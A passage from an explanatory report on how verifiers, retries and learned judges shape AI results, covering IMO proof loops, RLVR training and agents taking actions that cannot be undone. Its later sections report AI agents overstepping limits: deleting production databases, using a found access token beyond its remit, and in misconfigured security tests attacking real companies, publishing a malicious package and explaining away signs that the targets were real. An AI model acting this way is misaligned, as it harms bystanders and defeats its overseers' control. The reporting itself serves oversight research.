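Both companies disclosed much less about how their systems found the proofs. Google said its model, Gemini Deep Think, explored several solutions in parallel and combined them before answering. It had trained the model on theorem-proving data and given it a curated collection of good solutions and general hints about IMO problems. It didn't say how many solutions the model explored or how it chose among them. OpenAI said it had followed the students' rules, with two sessions of four and a half hours and no internet access, but its announcement didn't include the number of drafts. Popular Science's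 *Human teens beat AI at an international math competition* notes that the organisers couldn't confirm how much computing power the systems used or whether people had intervened.

These gaps matter because a loop of checking and repair can greatly improve a model's score. Later in 2025, Yichen Huang and Lin Yang reached gold-medal level on the same problems by running publicly available models in such a loop.

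### Draft, critique, repair

The best-documented loop is the one Nvidia entered in the 2026 olympiad, which Moshkov, Ge and colleagues (2026) describe in *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold*. It uses three versions of the company's Nemotron 3 Ultra model, namely the released one and two with further training on proofs. It has no proof checker, tools or internet access. For each problem, the system works as follows:

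1. **Draft.** The three versions write 384 proofs. Eight different prompts suggest different approaches, such as starting with lemmas or looking for a counterexample.
2. **Critique.** The two retrained versions each judge every proof eight times, without a reference solution. A judgment lists the faults and gives a score of 1 for a complete proof, 0.5 for one with minor errors and 0 for one with a fatal error.
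3. **Accept.** If all 16 judgments give a proof a score of 1, the system accepts it and stops searching at the end of the round.
4. **Repair.** Otherwise, the system takes up to 16 of the best proofs and attaches up to eight critiques to each. The three versions write 192 revised proofs, which go back to step 2. The search lasts at most eight rounds.
5. **Submit.** All three versions mark the finalists from 0 to 7, and the system submits the proof with the highest average. If it never accepted a proof, it submits the best one it has.

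Official IMO graders gave the system 30 points, one more than it needed for gold. It got full marks on four problems and one point on each of the other two. The judges had unanimously accepted a proof for each of those four problems but for neither of the other two, so their decisions to stop or continue were right on all six.

Their scores were less accurate. By the deadline, the scores of the best proofs implied a total of about 32 points, and a jury of three models from other companies later gave about the same total. The extra two points came from the two unsolved problems. Moshkov and colleagues attribute the overscoring to a blind spot that the models share.

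The whole run generated 2.31 billion tokens and took 4,785 GPU-hours, each an hour of work by one Nvidia GB200 chip. It had produced all the submitted proofs by 1,464 GPU-hours. Much of the remaining time went on the two unsolved problems, without any improvement before the deadline. Nvidia then let the search continue on Problem 6. After nearly eight and a half hours it produced a better proof, which independent mathematicians unofficially gave four points out of seven.

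Repairing drafts helped much more than generating extra ones. On 30 practice problems, the system had accepted a proof for 13 after the first round and for 23 after the second. In a separate test of first-round drafts with a more lenient panel, increasing one version's drafts from 128 to 256 raised the number of problems with an accepted proof only from 13 to 14.

### How accurate the judges have to be

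Moshkov and colleagues checked the judges on 300 proofs from the practice problems. They counted a proof as right if the jury of outside models gave it full marks. The last column shows the ratio t/f from the ceiling formula, which is how much a judge's acceptance multiplies the odds that a proof is right.

| Rule for accepting a proof | Wrong proofs accepted | Right proofs rejected | Odds multiplied by |
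|---|---|---|---|
| Released version, 8 of 8 judgments | 31.6% | 22.8% | 2.4 |
| Two retrained versions, at least 12 of 16 | 25.4% | 30.9% | 2.7 |
| Two retrained versions, at least 14 of 16 | 17.0% | 59.4% | 2.4 |
| Two retrained versions, all 16 (the rule used) | 1.1% | 81.3% | 17 |

The verifier rejects four out of five correct proofs, but in this loop most of those rejections only delay the result. A rejected proof stays in the pool, where the system can revise it or submit it at the end. Accepting a wrong proof is more serious because it stops the search. The strict rule is therefore sensible, and it works largely because the two versions make different mistakes. The more accurate version alone would have accepted eight wrong proofs, and the other rejected six of those.

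The remaining two proofs had flaws that this method can't catch. One had a small formal gap and lost one point. The other got no points because it relied on a false claim about symmetry, and a counterexample refuted its answer. All three versions had given both proofs full scores in every judgment, so collecting more judgments from any of them would probably not have helped.

The 1.1% figure may be too low. It rests on only two errors, and the jury that labelled the proofs was also made up of models. That jury was too generous on the two contest problems the system failed to solve. The sample also contains an unusually large share of difficult, high-scoring proofs, so the rates don't apply directly to all the drafts the system writes.

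In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared model judges with human experts. They planted subtle errors in correct solutions to the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad, producing 48 solutions with marks from 0 to 7. They measured agreement on a scale where 1 means identical marks and 0 means no better than chance. Two experts agreed at 0.76. The best model reached 0.53 when given just the problem and the solution, and no model reached 0.70 even with a reference solution and a marking scheme.

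Some models gave marks that were far too high. When each model read a proof once with all the marking materials, Kimi-K2.5's marks were 2.2 points too high on average and Gemini 3 Pro's were 1.4 points too high, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash's were slightly too low. Taking the most common mark from 16 readings improved agreement only a little.

These results are compatible with Nvidia's medal because the two tasks are different. Ospanov and colleagues asked for the exact mark on a proof with a deliberately hidden error. Nvidia's loop mainly has to recognise a complete proof, can still succeed if it rejects most proofs, and uses judges trained for the purpose. The medal therefore doesn't show that a general-purpose model can mark students' proofs.

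### Perfect scores in 2026

Huawei and the social media company Xiaohongshu, also known as RedNote, announced full marks at the 2026 olympiad. Seven of the 666 students also got full marks. The Standard's *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest* reports that companies received the problems after the students' exam and had to submit their solutions within a time limit. According to Xiaohongshu, the rules prohibited human intervention and the IMO organisers graded the submissions. The Chinese news site 中华网, in *Agent全球首次满分攻克IMO赛题，华为小艺数学推理能力新跃迁* (2026), quotes the IMO's president, Gregor Dolinar, congratulating Huawei on its 42 points.

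The grading is reliable, but neither result isolates the performance of a learned judge. Xiaohongshu's system generated proofs recursively and used tools to evaluate and improve them, according to *Dots studio releases dots3-note Preview* (van Weelie, 2026). The company later released a related model, but not the version that competed or the software around it. Huawei also used a system built for contests. It turns a problem into a formal representation and can call programs for algebra and geometry, according to *华为小艺AI以满分42分摘得IMO 2026金牌，AI智能体首次满分攻克国际数学奥赛* (钟, 2026). Neither description gives the number of drafts. Outside checks may have helped both systems, so Nvidia's 30 points are better evidence about learned judges than either perfect score.

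Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports a cleaner perfect score. The model wrote four independent solutions to each problem, with no tools or surrounding loop. A panel of three models, using marking schemes, judged all 24 solutions correct. Human experts then marked one solution per problem, chosen in advance, and gave each full marks. The IMO didn't grade these solutions, but because they were chosen in advance, the experts' result can't come from picking the best of the four.

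Each solution was limited to 256,000 tokens, so all six used at most about 1.5 million. That is less than a thousandth of what Nvidia's system generated for a lower score. As in programming contests, the strongest models now do most of their checking within a single attempt.

The surrounding system can still determine which medal a weaker model's score would earn. *Apodex 1.1* (2026) reports 18.5 points on the 2026 problems for one model in a simple loop and 30.5 for a team of agents using the same model. *AutoFyn Technical Report* (2026) compares models in its own agent system with the same models in their developers' coding agents. GLM 5.2 rose from 20.7 points to 32.0 in AutoFyn's system, while Claude Fable 5 had full marks in both. None of the weaker models solved Problem 3 in any of their 18 runs, so there were limits to how much either kind of system could help. The systems differ in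 several ways, including their tools and running time, so the gains can't all be credited to critique and repair.

Cline's *DeepSeek wins IMO Gold on 12 cents* describes the cheapest reported gold-level score. DeepSeek V4 Flash scored 30 points on the 2026 problems for 12 cents, about 140 times less than Claude Fable 5 cost. But models graded those proofs, and a two-point error like the one in Nvidia's estimate would have put the score below the gold threshold.

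### Compared with systems that use Lean

Lean can check a finished proof by running one program, while Nvidia's system needed up to 6,144 model judgments for the first round of drafts alone. On the practice problems, writing those drafts took about 89 million tokens per problem. On three contest problems, the system stopped after one round, having used between 218 and 253 million tokens per problem for drafting and judging together. These figures suggest that judging used more tokens than writing, although the two sets of problems differ. A Lean-based system avoids most of the tokens spent on judging but has to write every step of the proof in code.

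Systems that work in ordinary language can attempt any problem as printed. In 2024 this was an advantage over Google DeepMind's formal approach, which needed a separate system for geometry and solved neither of the combinatorics problems. The advantage has largely disappeared at the olympiad. *Humanize Olympiad Agents* (2026) reports Lean proofs for all six of the 2026 problems, starting from statements that the company Axiom Math had already formalised. Leang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Magenta*, also solved all six, starting from the ordinary text. Their system used a small 7-billion-parameter model for the informal mathematics and larger models for some of the other steps.

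A system that judges its own prose can accept an invalid step, as Nvidia's did with the false symmetry. Lean rejects invalid steps, but a system that uses it may still formalise the wrong problem. In Magenta, one model writes the Lean statement and another judges whether it matches the original problem, so Leang and colleagues call the result a "soft certificate". This judge only has to compare a short statement with the problem, instead of finding a mistake anywhere in a long proof.

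Human grading also has limits. A co-author of *Nemotron-Cascade 2* who is a former IMO gold medalist graded the model's solutions to the 2025 problems. The solution to Problem 2 was such a long coordinate calculation that the team used a model grader with a reference solution instead. Its length would not have been an obstacle to checking if the proof had been written in Lean.

### How the judges learned to judge

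Nvidia's and Claude's results show that a system can write correct olympiad proofs without using an outside checker, but not that it could have learned to do so without one. The training of DeepSeekMath-V2, on which Nvidia based its loop, illustrates this difference.

Models trained by rewarding correct final answers often declare flawed proofs valid. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) wanted to fix this in *DeepSeekMath-V2*. Even a model they trained to write proofs tended to call its own work correct when a separate verifier could easily find faults.

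To train that verifier, the team collected 17,503 proof problems from a contest website, generated proofs and had mathematicians score a sample of them. The team rewarded the verifier for matching those scores, but it could give a bad proof the right score while inventing the faults. The mathematicians therefore also scored the verifier's critiques, and the team used those scores to train a second model that checks whether the reported faults are real. Adding this check raised the average quality of the critiques from 0.85 to 0.96, as measured by the second model itself.

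The verifier's scores then served as the reward for writing proofs. In the last two rounds of training, the models labelled new proofs without human help. They treated a proof as correct if the second model confirmed none of the faults found in repeated critiques. The finished system kept a pool of proofs, judged each one 64 times and revised the best until one passed every check. Experts marked the final proofs and judged that the system had solved five of the six Olympiad problems from 2025.

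So the mathematicians' marks were part of the system even though nobody consulted a mathematician during the search. Nvidia's judges probably reflect some of that expertise, because they were trained partly on proofs and critiques written by a later DeepSeek model and partly with rewards modelled on those of DeepSeekMath-V2.

The automatic labelling is the best evidence that a learned judge can improve beyond the examples that people marked. Shao and colleagues say that the labels agreed well with expert opinion, but their judges had already learned from experts, and the new problems were of the same kind. Training the first judge would be much harder in a field with few marked examples.

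Proofs also suit this method because a reader with enough skill and patience can find any error from the text alone. By contrast, the same judge could read a plan for a chemistry experiment 64 times without establishing whether the reaction would work.

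## Training a model on answers that passed a check

Developers can use a verifier's results to train the generator to write more answers that pass, as well as to choose among finished answers. DeepSeekMath-V2's developers did this training with a learned judge as the verifier. When the verifier is a program that runs tests or compares an answer with the known one, researchers call the method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Much of the recent progress in mathematics and programming comes from RLVR, but researchers disagree about whether it gives a model new abilities.

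### How a verdict becomes a lesson

Most of the studies below use a version called GRPO, which compares answers to the same problem with each other:

1. The current model writes a group of answers to a problem, often eight or 16.
2. The verifier gives each answer a score of 1 for a pass or 0 for a fail.
3. The training software subtracts the group's average from each score and divides by the group's standard deviation, which measures how much the scores vary. The result is the answer's advantage.
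4. The software slightly adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output. Answers with a positive advantage become more probable and those with a negative one less probable.

If two of eight answers pass, the average score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each passing answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each failing one has an advantage of −0.58. The model is updated using these advantages, then writes new answers, and the cycle repeats.

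If all eight answers fail, the average score is 0, and if all eight pass, it is 1. In both cases every score equals the average, so subtracting the average leaves 0. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that the verifier's scores then contribute nothing to the update. This happens often. If the model solves a problem once in 100 attempts, all eight answers fail 92% of the time, and all eight pass just as often if it fails once in 100. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) note in *A Primer in Post-Training Reasoning Data* that DAPO, a variant of GRPO, discards such groups.

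The zero comes from comparing scores within the group. If the software instead scores every failure as −1 and subtracts nothing, training on eight failures makes those eight answers less probable. Other answers become more probable, but the scores give no information about which of them are correct.

A simpler method, rejection sampling, keeps the accepted answers and trains the model to imitate them, just as it learned to predict ordinary text. STaR is an early example, and AlphaProof's training on its own checked proofs used the same idea. If the samples are fresh and the updates are small, rejection sampling pushes the model in the same average direction on each problem as GRPO, because making right answers more probable makes wrong ones less probable. But it doesn't use the rejected answers, which generally makes the updates noisier, and easy problems dominate the training data. With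 100 attempts at each, a problem with a 90% success rate supplies about 90 accepted answers and a problem with a 1% rate supplies about one. Developers can correct this imbalance by limiting how many answers they keep per problem.

### New ability or better odds

Suppose training raises a model's chance of solving a problem in one attempt from 2% to 90%. That matters a great deal to a user who wants one answer. But before training, the model already had a 99.4% chance of solving the problem at least once in 256 attempts, so training may only have made it likely to give on the first attempt a right answer that it could already reach in many.

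Researchers therefore compare the trained model with the base model (the same model before this training) at large k. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model on six sets of mathematics problems, each before and after training. They also tested related models on programming and on mathematics problems with pictures. The largest k was usually 128 or 1,024. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them as k grew. On Minerva, a set of university-level science and mathematics questions, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about nine points at 128 attempts.

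In a separate experiment, they trained the 7-billion-parameter model on 2,000 olympiad-style problems and tested it on 821 others:

| Training steps | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

After 150 training steps, the trained model scored below the base model at 256 attempts, but the gap is too small to mean much, and three of the five other training methods tested scored slightly above the base model. The decline after 450 steps is clearer. The two models also solved largely the same problems. On the 2024 AIME, the base model solved 23 of 30 problems at least once, and the trained model solved 19 of those 23 and no others.

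Yue and colleagues concluded that RLVR makes existing solutions easier to sample but adds no fundamentally new reasoning. Their evidence supports this for the models they tested, but it is weaker for the largest commercial systems, whose developers train bigger models for much longer. For example, OpenAI's o3 learned to test its own programs during such training.

### Lucky guesses at large k

One reply is that the base models were often guessing, since even blind guesses score highly on AIME when k is large. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, therefore counted an attempt as a success only if the answer was correct and a model judge found the reasoning correct too. They compared the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with a version trained by DAPO. By this measure, the trained model scored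 higher on the 2024 and 2025 AIME problems at every k up to 1,024. The difference was less apparent on two easier sets, and the trained model did no better on Minerva.

Guessing can't explain the whole pattern, because the base models also overtook the trained ones in programming, where a guess almost never passes a full set of tests. Yue and colleagues had also read the reasoning behind right answers to the hardest problems the base model solved. They found at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 GSM8K problems and five of six AIME problems, leaving out one unclear case. But the AIME sample is tiny, and the judge's results suggest that guesses inflated the base model's scores there.

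### Training that widened coverage

Some studies have found that training extends what a model can solve. Wen and colleagues cite AceReason-Nemotron, whose developers reported significant gains at up to 1,024 attempts, especially in programming. ProRL, which trained for longer and on more kinds of tasks, found new reasoning patterns but also some loss of coverage.

In the clearest case, Sun, Cao and colleagues (*RL Grokking Recipe*, 2025) adapted a puzzle game about sorting robots into a programming task with a newly invented language, so the model could not have seen solutions before. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model solved none of the test puzzles in 128 attempts at each. Ordinary pass-or-fail training made no progress because every attempt in every group failed.

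They overcame this by first rewarding each program for the share of tests it passed. Under this reward alone, almost no programs passed every test, but the model improved enough to produce an occasional full solution. They then switched to the pass-or-fail reward. For about 450 steps the model solved fewer than 1% of the puzzles, then its success rate rose abruptly to nearly 100%. A richer verifier, which gave partial credit, had made the new ability reachable.

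In each of three rounds, Cai and colleagues picked 20 problems near or just beyond the limit of what a model could solve in 256 attempts, trained the model on a teacher's worked solutions to them, and then applied GRPO. Across five models and three sets of mathematics problems, pass@256 ended 9.8 points above the base models on average, compared with 0.5 points below after ordinary RLVR. The teacher's solutions added outside knowledge, so the gain can't be attributed to the verifier alone.

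The effect of this training depends heavily on what the model could already do. Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026), in *Select and Improve*, tested this on arithmetic puzzles with disguised numbers. Some puzzles asked for the result of a series of operations, which is easiest to find by working forwards. Others gave the result and asked for the starting number, which is easiest to find by working backwards. They first taught a small model one or both methods, then trained it with GRPO on longer puzzles. Models that knew both methods learned which one suited each puzzle and reached at least 95% accuracy. Models that knew only one method did not invent the other, and their accuracy levelled off at about 60% if they knew the forward method and about 50% if they knew the backward method.

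Results on combining skills are mixed. *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) reports that a model learned through training to combine skills in a new way when it already had each skill, and that it stayed ahead of the untrained version at up to 512 attempts per problem. *OMEGA* (2025) found that training on separate mathematical skills seldom helped with problems that combined them, and that accuracy on problems needing a new strategy stayed near zero.

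### Why coverage can shrink

An average can hide gains and losses that cancel out. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tracked 976 problems through the training of a 7-billion-parameter model. The trained model solved 38 of the 265 problems that the base model never solved in 256 attempts, but failed to solve 152 of the 711 that the base model had solved.

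The trained model solved more than half of the 38 gained problems only once, which is weak evidence of improvement. If training did not change a problem's chance of being solved, a single success in the 512 attempts was as likely to come after training as before. Some of the losses are also due to chance, but the base model had solved 91 of the 152 lost problems at least twice. So training probably made some problems newly solvable and a larger number no longer solvable.

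*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, from July 2026, calls this pattern pass@k inversion and attributes it to losses on problems that the base model solves between about 0.2% and 10% of the time. At a 0.2% success rate, 98% of groups of eight sampled answers contain no right answer, and the model learns nothing from those groups. Meanwhile, training on easier problems changes the same parameters and makes the model's answers less varied, so the rare correct approach can disappear before training samples and rewards it.

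The paper's own measurements are doubtful. Its scores for the base model and one of its three GRPO runs match those of Yue and colleagues to the decimal, so they can't count as independent confirmation. It also reports an average of 654 lost problems in the rarely solved group but only 201 among all problems, which is impossible because the total includes that group. The figures from Chen, Zheng and colleagues give the diagnosis some separate support, since the base model had solved 120 of the 152 lost problems fewer than five times in 256 attempts, though such problems are also the easiest to lose by chance.

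The loss is at least partly avoidable. Chen, Zheng and colleagues found that most of the training after the fifth pass through the problems was wasted or harmful. On two harder test sets, pass@1 rose only from 37.3% to 37.7% between the fifth and twentieth passes, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. They then tried skipping problems with at least four right answers in a group of eight, giving the most weight to problems with none, and penalising wrong answers. On OlympiadBench, this raised pass@1 from 28.5% to 37.1% and left pass@256 at the base model's 78.5%, whereas a standard method had lowered it to 68.7%.

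### When the verifier teaches the wrong lesson

A false positive during training does lasting damage because training makes the wrong answer more probable. Suppose a model can't solve a certain problem, but the tests accept 1% of its wrong programs. About 92% of groups of eight contain only failures and provide no training signal under GRPO. In nearly all the others, a single wrong program passes and gets an advantage of 2.65, compared with 1 for a passing program when half the group passes. The model's only training signal on this problem therefore comes from false positives, and it is strong. Each false positive also makes the same mistake more likely to appear and be rewarded in the next group.

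When the model sometimes solves a problem properly, training reinforces those right answers as well as the false positives. Wen and colleagues prove that, with large groups, GRPO favours sound reasoning on average if sound reasoning is more likely than unsound reasoning to lead to an accepted answer.

They also repeated DAPO's training on about 17,000 mathematics questions. The verifier checked only the final answer, so an unsound argument with the right answer earned the full reward. After 180 steps, the model answered most of the easier questions correctly nearly every time, but the model judge found flawed reasoning behind a substantial fraction of those right answers. On harder questions, the share of answers that were right rose faster than the share of those right answers that had sound reasoning. Both shares kept rising, so the training improved the model's reasoning on average while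 rewarding many bad arguments. The judge was a small model, so its verdicts are approximate.

Models also learn from a verifier's false negatives. If the verifier rejects right answers that aren't in the expected place, the model learns to put them there. Chen, Zheng and colleagues found that the base model's scores rose on every benchmark when they accepted a right answer in any box marking a result. They attribute part of the gain from short RLVR runs to better presentation, which is useful but isn't an improvement in mathematical ability.

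### What a forecaster can infer

A high pass@k on a task with a verifier that is easy to run is a warning that training may soon make the model reliable at that task, because right answers already occur often enough for the verifier to find and reward them. *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) cites a theoretical result that reinforcement learning in many cases needs good coverage by the base model to succeed.

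But pass@k is a poor guide to how much training will improve a model. Yue and colleagues' 450-step training run closed about two-thirds of the gap between the base model's pass@1 and pass@256 on MATH problems, but less than a third on olympiad-style ones. A forecaster should also subtract the score expected from guessing from pass@k, and check whether the successes are spread over many problems or come from a few easy ones.

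A pass@k of zero is only modest reassurance that a model won't learn a task through training. It suggests that pass-or-fail training will stall, but on the sorting puzzles a model went from no successes in 128 attempts to almost complete mastery once the verifier gave partial credit. A developer with a few good worked solutions may also be able to get training started.

The verifier has to be fast because training uses it so often. The 450-step run needed 128 problems × 8 answers × 450 steps, or about 460,000 checks. A program can do that many during a training run, but a laboratory that tested ten candidates a day would need 126 years.

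Where no such verifier exists, developers need a substitute. A learned judge can grade many answers, but developers have to train it, and the generator may learn to exploit its mistakes. Imitating a stronger model requires no verifier during training, and Yue and colleagues found that a model trained this way outscored its base model at every k they tested. Imitation requires a stronger model that can already do the task, so it can spread an ability to weaker models but doesn't explain how the first model would acquire it.

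## Actions that cannot be retried

A model can fail hundreds of thousands of times in training because a rejected answer changes nothing outside the computer that checks it. An agent that issues refunds or manages a company's servers can safely fail far less often. Generate-and-test works best when the system detects every failure, failures do little damage, and each attempt starts from the same state. Without those conditions, extra attempts help much less and can do harm.

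### A task of 20 steps

Suppose a task has 20 steps, all of which must succeed, and an agent gets each one right 95% of the time. With one try per step, it completes the task 0.95²⁰, or 36%, of the time. Now suppose a perfect check after each step allows up to three tries. All three tries at a step fail 0.05³ of the time, or once in 8,000, so the agent completes the task 99.75% of the time.

Some failures can't be repaired, such as an email sent to the wrong person. Let p be the chance of success on each try and r the share of failures that are irreparable. With unlimited retries, a step ends in either a success or an irreparable failure, and the probability that it ends in success is

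p / (p + (1 − p)r)

If one failure in ten is irreparable, the agent's success rate is 99.5% per step, or 90% over 20 steps. The table shows how often the agent completes the task with perfect checks and unlimited retries.

| Share of failures that are irreparable | 20 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| All | 36% | 0.6% |
| Half | 59% | 7% |
| One in ten | 90% | 59% |
| One in a hundred | 99% | 95% |

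This is the same formula as the ceiling for an imperfect verifier, with irreparable failures in place of false positives. A failure the agent doesn't notice has the same effect as one it can't repair, since the step stays wrong either way.

Retries can also hide how good the model is. Without retries, raising its accuracy per step from 95% to 99% raises the success rate on the 20-step task from 36% to 82%. With perfect checks and up to three tries per step, the same improvement adds only about 0.25 percentage points.

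The cost of failure matters most in long searches. A system that succeeds once in 10,000 attempts fails 9,999 times on average before its first success. Those failures cost about $100 in total if each uses one cent of computing, but about $500,000 if each uses up $50 of laboratory materials.

### When a retry repeats the action

A wrong action often looks like a success. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) calls this a silent failure. In its example, a command with an invented option still runs but does something slightly different from what the agent intended, and the agent builds later steps on the mistake.

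A check can also report failure when an action has succeeded. Suppose an agent renews a $1,200 subscription and the payment goes through, but the connection drops before the confirmation arrives. The agent's software registers an error and sends the request again, so the customer pays twice. A false negative does less harm when a system is only writing programs, because it just wastes an attempt.

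Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026), in *UndoBench*, tested Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.2 on 12 business workflows of this kind. They ran each task once normally and once with a fault, and counted how often the agent recovered on tasks it could complete normally:

| Fault | Response | Recovered |
|---|---|---|
| The connection failed before any change | Retry | 78% |
| The change went through but the confirmation was lost | Retry | 21% |
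| The change went through but the confirmation was lost | Retry, with a server that ignores duplicates | 97% |

The agent's software computes an identifying key from the task and the details of each request, and attaches it to the request. A repeated request therefore has the same key as the original, and a server that has stored the key doesn't carry out the request again. This removed all the duplicates without changing the model.

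Simple retries never worked on the four workflows where the researchers could test faults that interrupted a change halfway. In one, an interrupted Git operation left behind a lock file that blocked every later attempt. Checking the state before retrying worked for the cloud workflow but not the other three, because an agent that can see the damage may still have no permitted way to repair it.

The recovery rates are imprecise because the experiment used only 12 workflows and simulated services. For Gemini 3.8 Flash, the margin of error for recovery after a lost confirmation runs from 3% to 44%. The retry software also repeated failed calls automatically, so the experiment tests automatic retrying at least as much as the model's judgment.

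### Tree search on websites

An agent that can return to an earlier state can explore several actions and keep the best. Koh, McAleer and colleagues (2024), in *Tree Search for Language Model Agents*, tried this with GPT-4o on copies of shopping sites, forums and other websites. At each page, the model proposed up to five actions. The system also used GPT-4o to judge from screenshots whether the agent had finished, was on track or had failed, and averaged 20 such judgments into a score. It then continued from the highest-scoring page, going back whenever another branch scored higher.

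Search raised the agent's success rate from 18.9% to 26.4% on VisualWebArena's 910 tasks, which involve images, and from 15.0% to 19.2% on WebArena's 812 tasks. On 200 of the VisualWebArena tasks, the agent solved 24.5% without search, 37.0% with search guided by a model judge, and 43.5% when the benchmark's own grader replaced the judge. Search with the model judge therefore produced about two-thirds of the improvement that search with the grader did. Running several complete attempts and picking the best one gave a success rate that levelled off at about 30%, which suggests that much of the benefit of search came from abandoning bad branches early.

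To return to an earlier page, the system reset the website to its starting state and repeated the actions that had led there. The browser's back button wasn't enough, because it could lose typed text or the position on the page. A customer can't reset a real shop, where repeating the actions might place an order twice and prices or stock could change in the meantime.

Koh and colleagues acknowledged that a real deployment would have to exclude destructive actions. They suggested blocking such actions with a classifier, writing rules for particular sites, or training a model to predict an action's effects so that the search could run in simulation.

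Later systems search more carefully. *WebOperator* (2025) reports 54.6% on WebArena with GPT-4o, using a search that considers the type of action and tries to backtrack safely. Other tree-search agents built on the same model had reached at most 37.2%. But WebArena is still a copy that researchers can reset, so the result does not show how well such a search would work on a live site.

### One attempt per customer

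Yao and colleagues tested agents on τ-bench, where simulated customers ask for refunds or changes to bookings. GPT-4o's success rate on the retail tasks fell from about 61% on a single try to about 25% when a task counted as solved only if all eight tries succeeded.

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran 15 models, up to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, five times on each of 26 airline tasks from τ-bench. They excluded the benchmark's other 24 airline tasks because other researchers had found errors in them. Removing the faulty tasks raised the models' accuracy but didn't reliably make their results more consistent, so bad grading can't explain all of the inconsistency.

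The models often failed when repeating a task they had already solved, even with the temperature set to zero where developers allowed it. The overall reliability score combines a model's consistency with how well it handles altered conditions and predicts its own success. Over 24 months of releases, this score improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA, a set of research and file-handling tasks.

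The closest recent figures for repeated success are more encouraging, although they come from different tasks than τ-bench's. On the 507 business workflows, Claude Opus 5's success rate fell only from 66.5% to 47.5% when all twenty tries had to succeed.

Rabanser and colleagues also looked at the harm done by failures on τ-bench. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation. The newest models broke the rules much less often, and serious violations were rare. These findings rely on a model judge, but they suggest that better models fail less often and that a smaller share of their failures are hard to repair.

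### Deleted databases

In July 2025 the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was testing an agent made by the company Replit when it deleted a live database. Fortune (2025) reports that the database held records of more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies, and that Lemkin had declared a freeze on changes.

A case from 2026 is better documented because the hosting company published its own account. On 24 April, the coding agent Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the production database and backups of PocketOS, a small software company, in nine seconds with a single request, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*.

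Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* describes how an AI agent deleted a storage volume at Railway, the hosting company. The agent was trying to fix something unrelated and decided that deleting the volume was a reasonable step. It found an access token on the user's computer that gave it control of the whole account. A person who deleted the volume through Railway's website would have had 48 hours to undo it, but the agent sent the request directly to Railway's API, which deleted the volume at once.

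Railway recovered all the data and added the same 48-hour delay to the programming interface. The delay makes the same mistake repairable but does not make the agent less likely to repeat it.

Two other cases from 2026 had different outcomes:

- A Claude Code agent deleted the production database of the education site DataTalks.Club after trying to remove duplicates it had created by mistake. Amazon's cloud service restored the data within 24 hours, as TechRepublic's *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company’s Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails* reports. The site's owner responded with more backups and daily tests of them, and made no changes to the agent.
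- An agent reportedly deleted the finished edit of a Swedish television season weeks before its release. The backup had failed, so the producers had to recut the season from raw footage, according to Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release*. The broadcaster blamed "the human factor", not AI.

These reports can't show how often agents delete data, since successful sessions don't make the news. They are better evidence about whether the damage can be repaired. PocketOS and DataTalks.Club could recover from the deletions, but the television producers lost months of editing, and the main difference was whether a backup worked.

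### Tests that reached real systems

In a cybersecurity test, a model normally attacks a practice machine, so it can fail and try something else without causing damage outside the test. In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which the tests were not isolated in this way. The Claude models' instructions said they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left the models connected to the real internet.

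To upload a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software, Claude Mythos 5 had to register with an email address. It first looked for a way to pay for a phone number, which the email provider required. When that failed, it found a free provider that PyPI hadn't blocked. It then published three versions of the package, and 15 real systems installed it. Mythos 5 used credentials leaked by one of those systems to enter a security company's database. In another incident, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name was similar to its fictional target's, downloaded user data and deleted records.

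Trying one approach after another is good practice in a sealed test, but outside one, each new attempt could affect people who had no part in the test.

Anthropic first treated the incidents mainly as operational failures, because the models kept describing the internet as simulated (*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026). By September it had concluded that the models were also at fault, because they had been reckless and had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing.

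To test this, Anthropic restarted Mythos 5 from points in the original run and edited the evidence it saw. Clearer signs that the environment was real didn't change its behaviour much, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. An internal research model had stopped its attack during the original incident after realising that the target was real, but it usually continued when Anthropic reran it, so its good behaviour in the single original run was partly luck.

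In a simulated version of the PyPI incident, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic is cautious about these figures because the models said, correctly this time, that they were in a simulation. The original tests also ran without the cybersecurity safeguards on Anthropic's released models, so they don't show how often such behaviour would occur in ordinary use.

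Anthropic was also slow to notice some of the damage, and a system can't retry or repair an action while nobody knows that it went wrong. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts but missed an incident from January 2026, which the company found only in August. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI took months to discover or disclose two incidents that it classed as critical.

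### Making actions repairable

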